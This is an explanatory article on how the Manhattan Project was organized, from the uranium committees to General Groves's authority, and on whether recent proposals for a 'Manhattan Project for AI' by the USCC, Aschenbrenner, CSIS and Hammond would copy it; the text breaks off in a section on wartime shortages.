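# How the Manhattan Project was organized, and whether it is a model for AI

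## What was the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from the summer of 1942 through a unit called the Manhattan Engineer District, and Army engineer Leslie Groves took charge that September. The project's scientists tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. The name has become shorthand for any large, urgent effort by a state to build something nobody has built before. Since 2024, a US congressional commission, officials and researchers have used it in discussing artificial intelligence.

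### Two materials, two bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) defines the critical mass as the amount of material at which each fission leads, on average, to one more. A smaller amount is stable, but an amount well above the critical mass explodes if it comes together fast enough.

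Ordinary uranium cannot fuel a bomb because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, whose nuclei mostly absorb neutrons without splitting. The useful variety, or isotope, is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent. Raising that share is called enrichment, and it is hard because the two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions. They differ only in weight, by three neutrons in a nucleus of 238 particles. A bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235. Laboratories could already sort atoms by weight in 1940, but a single instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010).

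The second route starts from uranium-238, the useless isotope. When it absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium, an element that the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his group identified at Berkeley in February 1941. Seaborg soon showed that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium by ordinary reactions. But making it requires a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile" because it was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium), and in 1941 nobody had built a working one. The plutonium also comes out mixed with intensely radioactive material, so operators must work behind thick concrete and extract it by remote control. Gosling estimates that going from Seaborg's laboratory experiment to a full separation plant meant scaling up roughly a billionfold.

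Even with enough uranium-235 or plutonium, the designers still had to assemble it quickly. The obvious method was a gun that fired one piece of uranium-235, too small to explode by itself, into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. This method fails with plutonium from a reactor, because some of it absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. These neutrons start the reaction before the two pieces have fully come together, causing what Groves, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, called "a fizzle". The bomb laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

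The remaining option was implosion, in which conventional explosives surround a ball of plutonium that is below its critical mass and squeeze it from all sides at once. In denser metal a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus before it escapes, so the same quantity of plutonium becomes critical. The shock wave has to be very nearly symmetrical, and in the summer of 1944 few people on the project expected to achieve that in time. The designers trusted the gun design enough to use it in combat without a full test, but they did not trust implosion, so they tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

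### The committee years, 1939 to 1941

Two radiochemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered fission in December 1938. The news reached American physicists the next month. Refugees from Europe, above all the Hungarian Leo Szilard, pressed hardest for government action. In August 1939, Szilard helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany might be working on them. In response, Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It first met on 21 October 1939.

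The committee received its first money in February 1940, when the Army and Navy provided $6,000 to buy materials for experiments at Columbia University on whether a chain reaction was possible. Its first substantial contract, $40,000 for Columbia, took effect in November 1940, a year after the committee had begun work. By then, only about $3,200 of the original $6,000 had been spent on graphite and cadmium. These figures come from *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the account that the government released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. By November 1941, the committee and its successors had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all. Over roughly the same period, the government had budgeted several million dollars for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

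In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under a new body for military research, the National Defense Research Committee. Its chairman, Vannevar Bush, was an engineer and science administrator with direct access to the president, so the change gave uranium research a powerful supporter as well as steadier funding. Nobody in this period was blocking the work, but the committee was not convinced that a bomb would arrive in time to matter. At its second meeting, in April 1940, it was willing to go ahead only "a step or two at a time", in the words of the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Enrico Fermi, the physicist running the Columbia experiments, had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. As late as the summer of 1940, Smyth records, it was an open question whether a chain reaction could be produced at all.

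In the spring of 1941, Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside review and got two discouraging answers. The first panel, in May, could not say when a bomb would be ready but thought it would certainly not be before 1945. It considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would make a poor explosive. The second panel, in July, supported further research for scientific reasons but could not promise any immediate use.

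The science still advanced. By March 1940 a group at Columbia, working with a physicist at Minnesota, had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that fissioned with slow neutrons, and scientists discovered plutonium within a year. But university laboratories did most of this early work, largely with money from private foundations. In two years the government contributed only small contracts and several reports.

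The committee period is the natural comparison for what came later, because the country, the problem and many of the scientists were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was at peace until December 1941 and, for much of the period, the physics did not yet justify building a factory. A more forceful committee could have spent more in 1940, but it is hard to say what it would have spent the money on.

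### From the British report to the Army

The push for a bomb came from Britain. In 1940 two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a fairly small quantity of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode through a chain reaction of fast neutrons. The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. The committee gave its conclusions in July 1941 in its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb*.

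In *MAUD Committee Report*, the committee's members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief". They now judged that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. That date was about a year and a half too early. They also observed that the Americans were directing most of their effort to producing energy rather than a bomb. Still, the report described a specific weapon with a method, a cost and a schedule, which neither academy panel had done.

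Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans had not reacted to the British findings. He discovered that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" without showing them to his committee, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mark Oliphant*. This probably explains less of the delay than the well-known story suggests, because Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had obtained a draft of the report through their own London office in mid-July.

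By then Bush was in a stronger position to act on it. In June 1941 Roosevelt had created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could develop weapons as well as study them, and made Bush its director. On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development without asking again. A third academy panel reported on 6 November. Much was still guesswork, and the panel's estimate of the critical mass ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms, but it agreed that a bomb was feasible. Bush announced a reorganization just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and that month he took the uranium work under his own supervision. Roosevelt formally replied to Bush on 19 January 1942 in a handwritten note, writing "OK" and advising him to keep the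 report in his own safe.

OSRD ran the project for about half a year. Its scientists compared ways of producing fissile material (material that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, here uranium-235 or plutonium), and in May 1942 they recommended taking four of them toward production. This meant building factories, which OSRD, a research agency, was not equipped to do. The Army's Corps of Engineers specialized in construction, and military control would also help with secrecy. On 17 June 1942 Roosevelt approved the plan and gave the Army responsibility for the plants. The proposed budget for 1943 reflected the shift, with $54 million for the Corps of Engineers and about $30 million for the scientists' remaining research and pilot plants.

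### Under the Army, 1942 to 1945

The Army established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, with its first headquarters in New York, and the whole project took its name from the district. After hesitating over the summer, the Army appointed Groves on 17 September to run the whole project. He had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Bush and Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a small Military Policy Committee above him, with members from the Army, the Navy and OSRD.

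Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a racket court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. The pile held 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and it produced half a watt. The experiment settled the project's oldest open question, whether a chain reaction could be sustained, nearly four years after the discovery of fission. On 28 December Roosevelt approved building full-scale plants.

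Three sites did most of what followed:

- Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium.
- Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in large reactors and extracted it.
- Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The sites varied greatly in size. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found from the district's personnel records that employment across the project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944; Gosling rounds the peak to 130,000. At most a couple of thousand of these people worked at Los Alamos. Nearly everyone else was building or operating plants, and turnover was high, averaging 20 percent a month in the construction force at Hanford. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb at some point before the end of the war.

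The project's progress was also uneven. In the middle of 1944, two years after the Army became involved, the main enrichment plant at Oak Ridge was running badly, a second plant had no working version of its most important component, and Los Alamos had just had to abandon its gun design for a plutonium bomb. That August, Groves told the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, to expect a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. Gosling thinks only the most optimistic people on the project would have made that forecast, but it turned out almost exactly right. Output at Oak Ridge improved over the winter, and Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945.

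The test on 16 July 1945, which Oppenheimer had named Trinity, released energy equal to about 18,600 tons of TNT. On 6 August a B-29 bomber dropped the uranium gun bomb, Little Boy, on Hiroshima. It killed about 70,000 people at once, and deaths from radiation and injuries brought the toll to 140,000 by the end of the year. The plutonium implosion bomb, Fat Man, killed about 40,000 in Nagasaki on 9 August, and 70,000 had died there by January 1946. Japan surrendered on 14 August. The Army kept control of the nuclear program until 1 January 1947, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over.

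### What the "three years" counts

Admirers of the project's speed usually say that it took three years. That is about right for the period from the start of Army control on 17 June 1942 to the bombing of Hiroshima, three years and seven weeks later. Counting from Groves's appointment to the Trinity test gives two years and ten months. Gosling, who is interested in the industrial achievement, counts two and a half years from early 1943.

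All of these leave out the earlier work. Groves took over nearly three years after the Uranium Committee first met, and the bomb took more than six and a half years from the discovery of fission. By the time the Army arrived, physicists knew which isotope they wanted, had discovered plutonium, had a rough idea of the critical mass and had identified several possible ways to make the material. Groves therefore inherited a problem that engineers could start on. "Three years" is the time it took to get from promising research to a weapon, and a comparison with AI is meaningful only if it starts from a similar point.

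Seven features of the wartime organization are relevant to whether anyone could repeat it for AI: Groves's authority, the money, the use of several methods at several sites, the private companies that built and ran the plants, the scientific leadership at Los Alamos, the secrecy, and the project's ability or inability to stop.

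## Who wants a Manhattan Project for AI, and what would they copy?

In American debate, "a Manhattan Project for AI" has at least three meanings. Some people use it as a slogan for urgency, because they think a rival is close behind. Others want Congress to give AI companies money and priority access to scarce supplies. A few want the government to centralize development by combining the companies' efforts into one project. Centralization would come closest to what the Army did in 1942, but the best-known official proposal is mainly for money and priority access.

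### A slogan for urgency

In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, one of the wartime sites (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). By July, his department had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and had indicated that it would use its powers to help the effort succeed (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). That month, Wright also tied the idea to a revival of nuclear energy, which would supply the electricity, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

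The phrase conveys that the stakes are high and that the United States is in a race, but not what the government would build, who would run and pay for the work, or what would become of the companies now doing it. An official who uses it could mean anything from faster permits for power plants to a state laboratory. The Genesis Mission, which Wright's department began in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research, a different goal from being first to build the most capable AI.

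### A request for contracts and priority

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study the national security side of trade with China, popularized the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI." Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), sent that November, made 32 recommendations. The commissioners listed ten as the most important, and the first was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 commissioners voted for the report, so the support was bipartisan, but a vote on the whole report doesn't show how strongly each member felt about this recommendation.

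AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The commission set a higher bar, but its definition was not quite consistent. It described systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and in the same sentence required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first condition and fail the second. Groves knew that success meant a bomb that exploded, but the head of an AGI program would need an agreed way to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

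The commission asked for two specific powers, which it set out in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024):

- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". A company could then plan on several years of government business instead of waiting for each annual budget.
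- The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can make suppliers fill certain orders before those of their other customers, and DX is the higher of the two ratings. A manufacturer of chips or electrical equipment would have to serve the AI program ahead of most military orders as well as commercial ones.

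The priority rating has a direct wartime precedent. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project used a rating called AAA to get scarce materials. Beyond that, the commission did not say how the program should be organized. It named no agency or person to run it, proposed no budget and attached no safety conditions.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave a few more details in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He argued that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also been contracts with industry. Private companies did build and run the wartime plants, but the government owned the plants and their output, and the Army decided what to build. Kuiken's version would send public money to companies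 that already own their models and data centers, and the commission did not settle who would own the AGI.

Axios also asked about the danger of humans losing control of such a system. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks "along the way" that the country would have to confront. But his preference doesn't address the danger Axios raised, because if nobody can control an AGI, it makes little difference which government paid for it.

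In the CSIS article, Major General Jake Kwon, a director of strategic operations at Army headquarters, and Benjamin Jensen, who runs the think tank's Futures Lab, make a more practical proposal. They argue that the scientists got the credit for the bomb while the Army built, guarded and supplied the sites, and that the Army could do similar work for AI. It could speed up contracting and call up engineers from the Reserve and National Guard for short assignments on data centers and power plants. Teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts and cyber specialists would help companies protect their sites. The Army would also train workers and use AI heavily itself.

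Under this plan, companies would still build and own most of the infrastructure. Kwon and Jensen mention multiyear government contracts, private finance for Army modernization, and deals to put commercial data centers on Army bases, but give no total cost. They expect the Army to work alongside the Energy Department, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and industry, with no single chief over all of them.

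Their case is stronger on security than on construction, since the Army has agents and intelligence that a company cannot get. Berg and Ho say that Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive for a project of that kind. Unlike the research agency that handed the bomb project to the Army in 1942, AI companies can already build their own facilities quickly, although they may still need help with electricity.

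The commission's recommendation would let the government buy from several companies and give their orders priority, without requiring any of them to merge, move or take instructions. Kwon and Jensen also describe the proposal as "a centralized, state-led effort", which goes further than the recommendation does.

### A plan to centralize development

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did predict a merger. *Situational Awareness*, his essay series from June 2024, forecast in the chapter *The Project* that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would decide the military balance between states. He finds it absurd that the government would leave its development to a start-up, and compares this to developing atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise".

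In his account, a few hundred researchers move to a secure location, and the project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading companies merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He thinks outright nationalization is possible, but that a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers is more likely. Its terms would be like those between the Defense Department and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing went from building bombers to airliners.

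Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues that the alternatives are worse. His arguments concern theft, command and safety.

The first reason is the risk of theft, which he thinks might be enough by itself to justify a government project. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubts that a private company could hold off the full effort of Chinese intelligence without government vetting, monitoring and physical protection.

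He argues that no chief executive should control what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world. He writes that courts, laws and elections have long restrained the American military, while the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that a government project would have more time to be careful. Competing companies may each rush ahead, even when all of them would prefer to go slower. A government running a single project with a clear lead could give up part of that lead, for example by delaying a training run for three months to check warning signs. Aschenbrenner admits that he is "not confident" a government project would handle such choices well, but he thinks the companies would do worse.

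The command argument is weaker than it looks, because control of nuclear weapons also rests with one person, the American president, who can order a launch alone. Gibbons compares this with the position of the people who run AI companies. She thinks the analogy is a useful warning about concentrated power, but adds that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority too. She also notes that a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas a released AI model does its damage later, through the many people who use it. A chain of command designed for launch orders would be of limited help with that kind of harm.

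A broader objection to the forecast is that armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and jet engines, yet the American government has mostly bought these from private industry without taking the industries over. It keeps the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leaves the rest in the open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their supply chain. Whether AI is comparable depends largely on whether advanced AI is dangerous as soon as someone has the weights, or only after a lot of further work to fit it to a military purpose. Aschenbrenner assumes that stolen weights would be "literally a copy of superintelligence". If he is right, the comparison with a bomb is fairly good. If most of the military value comes from the later work, a government could protect the applications and leave the companies alone.

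One fairly predictable effect of centralization is that it would put more computing power behind a single model. Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the government starts, that pools private computing resources, and that spends a share of national income comparable to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. In July 2025 they estimated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as went into GPT-4. Pooling alone, without new money, would give the largest project four or five times the computing power it would otherwise have had. They assumed ample funding and political support, and they acknowledge that such a jump would first require smaller trial runs, which more money cannot easily speed up. Their estimate covers only the size of the computation, not how capable the resulting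 model would be.

A year before Aschenbrenner, the economist Samuel Hammond proposed centralizing AI work for nearly the opposite reason, to ease the race between companies. His article *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published in Politico in May 2023, called on the government to bring together OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The government would own highly secure data centers, cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. The companies would remain separate but would have to cooperate on safety research. Hammond borrowed the guarded site and the gathering of talent from the wartime project.

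### Which wartime features the proposals use

The table compares the three proposals for winning the race with the seven features of the wartime organization. It leaves out Wright, who offered a slogan but did not propose an organization, and Hammond, whose project had a different purpose.

| Feature | USCC | Situational Awareness | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Invoked in part: priority over other orders, but nobody in charge | Invoked: one government chain of command | Invoked in part: a large Army role beside other agencies |
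| Money | Invoked: multiyear funding, no sum | Invoked: trillions of dollars from Congress | Invoked: government contracts and private finance, no sum |
| Parallel methods and sites | Ignored | Rejected in effect: the labs merge | Invoked in part: many firms and sites |
| Contractors | Invoked: AI, cloud and data center companies | Invoked: a joint venture or defense-style contracts | Invoked: companies build most of it with Army help |
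| Scientific leadership | Ignored | Invoked in name: Oppenheimer, with no word on choosing a successor | Rejected: a network of firms instead of secluded scientists |
| Secrecy | Ignored | Invoked against spies, rejected toward Congress | Invoked in part: counterintelligence and guarded sites |
| Ability to stop | Ignored | Invoked in part: delays to training runs | Ignored |

Money and contractors are the only features that all three proposals clearly adopt, and AI already has a good deal of both. The proposals contain much less about the features that distinguished the wartime project from ordinary government purchasing, such as having one person in charge and several competing methods under one management.

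In the row on parallel methods, the wartime example conflicts with Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the AI companies. In 1942 the project's leaders did not know which way of making fissile material would work, so they pursued several. Today's AI companies provide some of that variety without anyone planning it, because each decides for itself how to train its models. Aschenbrenner wants to combine them to save computing power and extend the American lead. A merged project could still run several lines of research, as the wartime one did, but somebody would have to insist on it, and he does not discuss this.

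He is more cautious about copying the project's secrecy. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, he writes in a footnote, and "we probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials. In another footnote he observes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one, so his plan would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. This departs greatly from the Manhattan Project, whose contractors handed over everything they made, because the AI companies in his joint venture would handle the finished product every day.

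Even so, this proposal, the most detailed of them, does not include a design for the project. Aschenbrenner calls the AI project's competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided and complains that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how to organize it. He also blames incompetent officials for the Manhattan Project's slow start from 1939 to 1941 and concludes that the government should step in early this time. This account leaves out the real doubts about the physics, so it makes the remedy look simpler than it was.

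### What has changed since 2024

The commission has not publicly repeated its request. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes no AGI program. The commissioners asked for tighter control of advanced chips, with Chinese customers renting access through the cloud instead of buying the hardware, and for a national goal in quantum computing by 2030. They also recommended a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run, the arrangement used at the wartime plants. One item, on technology competition with China, is classified, so the commission may have renewed the proposal there.

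The commission has not disowned the idea either. *Two Loops*, a research paper it published in March 2026, still relied on the 2024 definition of AGI. Kuiken had become vice chair by the time the commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the new recommendations on AI would require security reviews before anyone used Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes in the United States. They would also make exporters of advanced chips certify that sales to China did not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans needed. Since 2024, then, the commission's public advice on AI has mostly been about sales to China and American use of Chinese technology.

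Aschenbrenner expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and to ask whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Washington was alarmed by September 2026, but the main argument that month was over whether to slow the development of the most advanced AI, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. President Trump, who had dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed a safety accord with the heads of the leading companies on 29 September.

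A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These steps fit Aschenbrenner's expectation that national security officials would become involved and that companies would agree to things "voluntarily". They fall well short of merging the companies, but his forecast runs until 2028.

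### The Manhattan Project among other nuclear borrowings

Scholars who turn to nuclear history for help with AI mostly look elsewhere than the wartime organization. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four groups:

- The early years of nuclear technology, including attempts to control it before and just after the first bombs.
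- International security, where researchers adapt ideas such as deterrence. One proposal relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance.
- International institutions and treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is a frequent model, and several researchers would control advanced chips as governments control fissile material.
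- Domestic safety rules, with lessons from the regulation and insurance of nuclear power plants.

None of these groups is about how to run a crash program. The works on 1938 to 1945 deal more with scientists' efforts at secrecy and restraint, and with spying, than with how Groves built his plants. This is partly because Hatz selected works on governing AI and reducing its risks. Still, politicians invoke the building of the bomb, while researchers mostly study how to live with it.

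Critics of the analogy can point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies dominate it, and that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. There is also no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the analogy can still be useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states, shows them failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed, but it shows that governments once seriously considered the idea.

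This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but it gives little support for repeating the Manhattan Project. Hatz distinguishes these looser uses from directly transferring a policy, which requires the two cases to be closely similar. Aschenbrenner's plan would transfer policy directly, and so, on a smaller scale, would the commission's request for priority over other orders. Both proposals therefore depend heavily on whether the conditions that made each wartime arrangement work also hold for AI.

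## How much authority did General Groves have, and could anyone hold it over AI?

The commission that asked Congress for an AI Manhattan Project named nobody to run it. Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, took only days to settle several matters that had gone unresolved all summer. His formal powers were narrower than the stories about him suggest. Much of what he could do depended on a president who had already approved the project and on superiors who mostly left him alone.

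### The first weeks

In April 1942 a scientific team picked the area around Knoxville, Tennessee, for the plants. Groves, then deputy chief of construction for the Army engineers, looked into it that summer and thought it suitable. But Colonel James Marshall, the first head of the Manhattan Engineer District (not General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff), put off buying the land, although the scientists wanted an immediate purchase. Gosling blames the caution of Marshall and his superiors. Marshall had some excuse, since none of the plants had a finished design, but waiting also delayed the workers' housing and the offices, which did not depend on the physics. Groves moved to obtain the site within two days of his appointment on 17 September.

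He needed other people's approval to do it. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson authorized the acquisition of 56,000 acres on 29 September, and on 6 October a federal court gave the Army possession from the following day. The Army used condemnation, the government's power to take private land for public use with compensation. War Department policy was normally to buy directly from owners, but condemnation let construction crews start before anyone had agreed on a price.

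More than 1,000 families lived on the land. Most had six weeks to leave and some had two. Owners protested the payments, and a House subcommittee held hearings in Tennessee in August 1943, but neither Congress nor the War Department gave them more money. Governor Prentice Cooper tore up the proclamation that closed the area to outsiders. Nichols, by then in charge of the district, offered him federal money for roads.

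The other early fight was over priorities. The War Production Board, a civilian agency, ran the system that decided whose orders a factory had to fill first. Since July the bomb project had been rated AA-3, the same as other war construction, and orders from more urgent programs could go ahead of its own. Groves wanted access to AAA, the highest rating. According to Book Summaries, which condenses his memoir, he got it from the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, by threatening to recommend that the government abandon the project.

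Manhattan District (1947), the district's history written by Army officers, describes the same concession without any threat. It dates the concession to 26 September, nine days after Groves's appointment, and quotes a later letter reminding Nelson that he had agreed that month to give the project the utmost help. So Nelson did agree in September, but the evidence for the threat is Groves's own account.

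Groves and the district engineer could give an AAA rating to any single item they could not otherwise get in time. The officers make clear that the project as a whole did not get this rating, which would have drawn attention to it. Its general rating stayed at AA-3 until March 1943. The board usually wanted a detailed justification for each use of AAA. Because secrecy ruled that out, one officer in the district's Washington liaison office issued the ratings himself and reported each one within 24 hours. The history calls this delegation "the only one of its kind".

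In early 1943, the district needed $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already carried a priority rating of AA-1. With a rating of AA-3, the district would have waited behind nearly all of them, so it raised the order to AAA.

James Conant, who advised Groves, thought the AAA power was one of the project's turning points, according to the Nuclear Museum. The district used it fairly sparingly, issuing AAA certificates for a little over $77 million of goods from October 1942 to March 1946, in a project that cost about $2 billion. But hardly anyone else could use the rating freely either. Over five months in the winter of 1944–45, the district accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA orders in the country, while the rest of the Army accounted for 23 percent and the Navy and all other users together for 36 percent.

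### Who answered to whom

On paper, Groves had several layers of authority above him. Roosevelt was at the top, and below him was the Top Policy Group of Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Stimson and General George Marshall. All three had other duties, so on 23 September Stimson held a meeting to set up a body to supervise Groves. Stimson wanted seven or nine members. Groves argued for three, because he could keep three people well informed, and then left to catch a train to Tennessee.

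Vannevar Bush chaired the resulting Military Policy Committee, with Conant as his alternate, and General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell represented the Army and Navy. Its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) puts the committee "in general charge" of developing and making the bomb and of plans for using it, with Groves "in executive charge of the work".

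The district engineer reported to Groves. Colonel James Marshall held the post until August 1943, when his former deputy, Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer with a doctorate, took over. Officers called area engineers supervised the work at each site. Groves described how this worked in practice during Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded about twenty years later. Nichols ran Oak Ridge. At Hanford, the area engineer, Franklin Matthias, nominally reported to Nichols but usually went straight to Groves. Groves ran Los Alamos himself and left Nichols the paperwork. Nichols also handled the Chicago laboratory, because Groves believed its director, Arthur Compton, liked Nichols better.

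Groves warned his district engineers that he would bypass them all the time and give orders directly to their subordinates. A subordinate who received conflicting orders from Groves and the district engineer had to say so at once.

The district's own history shows that its main office stayed in New York until the late summer of 1943 and then moved to Oak Ridge, although Gosling writes that Groves moved the headquarters to Washington. Groves set up his own small command office in Washington, close to the people whose help he needed. He said the liaison office that handled procurement there was bigger than the rest of his office put together.

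### What he could decide alone

Groves had considerable freedom in how he carried out the program. He could enlarge a plant, press a contractor or replace a production process without a hearing in Washington. He could also delegate that freedom. When the porous metal barrier for one of the enrichment plants was causing severe problems, he told Nichols to start anything costing up to $5 million that had the slightest chance of working.

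Groves took control of research more quietly. At first he was responsible only for building and running the plants, while Bush's research agency, the OSRD, managed the laboratories. Groves and Bush decided that this split would cause delays. Groves recalls in the memoir extracts in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025) that they replaced each OSRD contract with an Army one when it expired. Some of the scientists apparently never noticed the change.

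The committee still made the largest decisions. On 10 December 1942 the Military Policy Committee (1942) decided to build a diffusion plant of 4,600 units and left Groves to arrange the construction. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the president free departments from the usual rules on contracts, including competitive bidding. But the committee still had to ask Roosevelt for permission to sign contracts worth more than the money in hand, and to protect contractors against claims for damage. Near the end of the war, Groves chose target cities subject to the approval of Stimson and General Marshall.

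Groves claimed that supervision became looser over time. He kept the committee's minutes, and said they at first recorded decisions the members had reached together. A new heading then appeared for decisions that Groves had reported to them, and it gradually replaced the others. He remembered sending General Marshall no report between December 1942 and August 1943. Groves thought this was a mistake on Marshall's part, though it was convenient for Groves himself.

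This probably exaggerates his independence. Bush was briefing Roosevelt, and Groves admitted that Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy, whom he saw from time to time, "undoubtedly" passed on what he heard. But the basic point is plausible. An office with a handful of staff could decide quickly because it spent little time explaining its decisions, and its superiors had agreed on the goal before Groves arrived.

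Groves's authority also depended on his own standing in Washington, and someone without it would have had less power in the same job. He had overseen Army construction at home and abroad, and he knew the officers who controlled supplies. He did not want Nichols to succeed him, partly because Nichols was young and lacked that experience. Groves thought Nichols would have lost the argument if General Lucius Clay, who managed Army procurement, had started cutting the project's supplies.

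### What he could not command

A high rating moved an order up the queue but did not increase the supply of copper. The magnets for the electromagnetic enrichment plant needed so much copper that a full order would have interfered with the production of artillery shells, so the district borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. In Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), another set of extracts from the memoir, Groves also describes a national shortage of pipe fitters that affected Hanford. The Army released soldiers who were union pipe fitters on condition that they took civilian jobs there.

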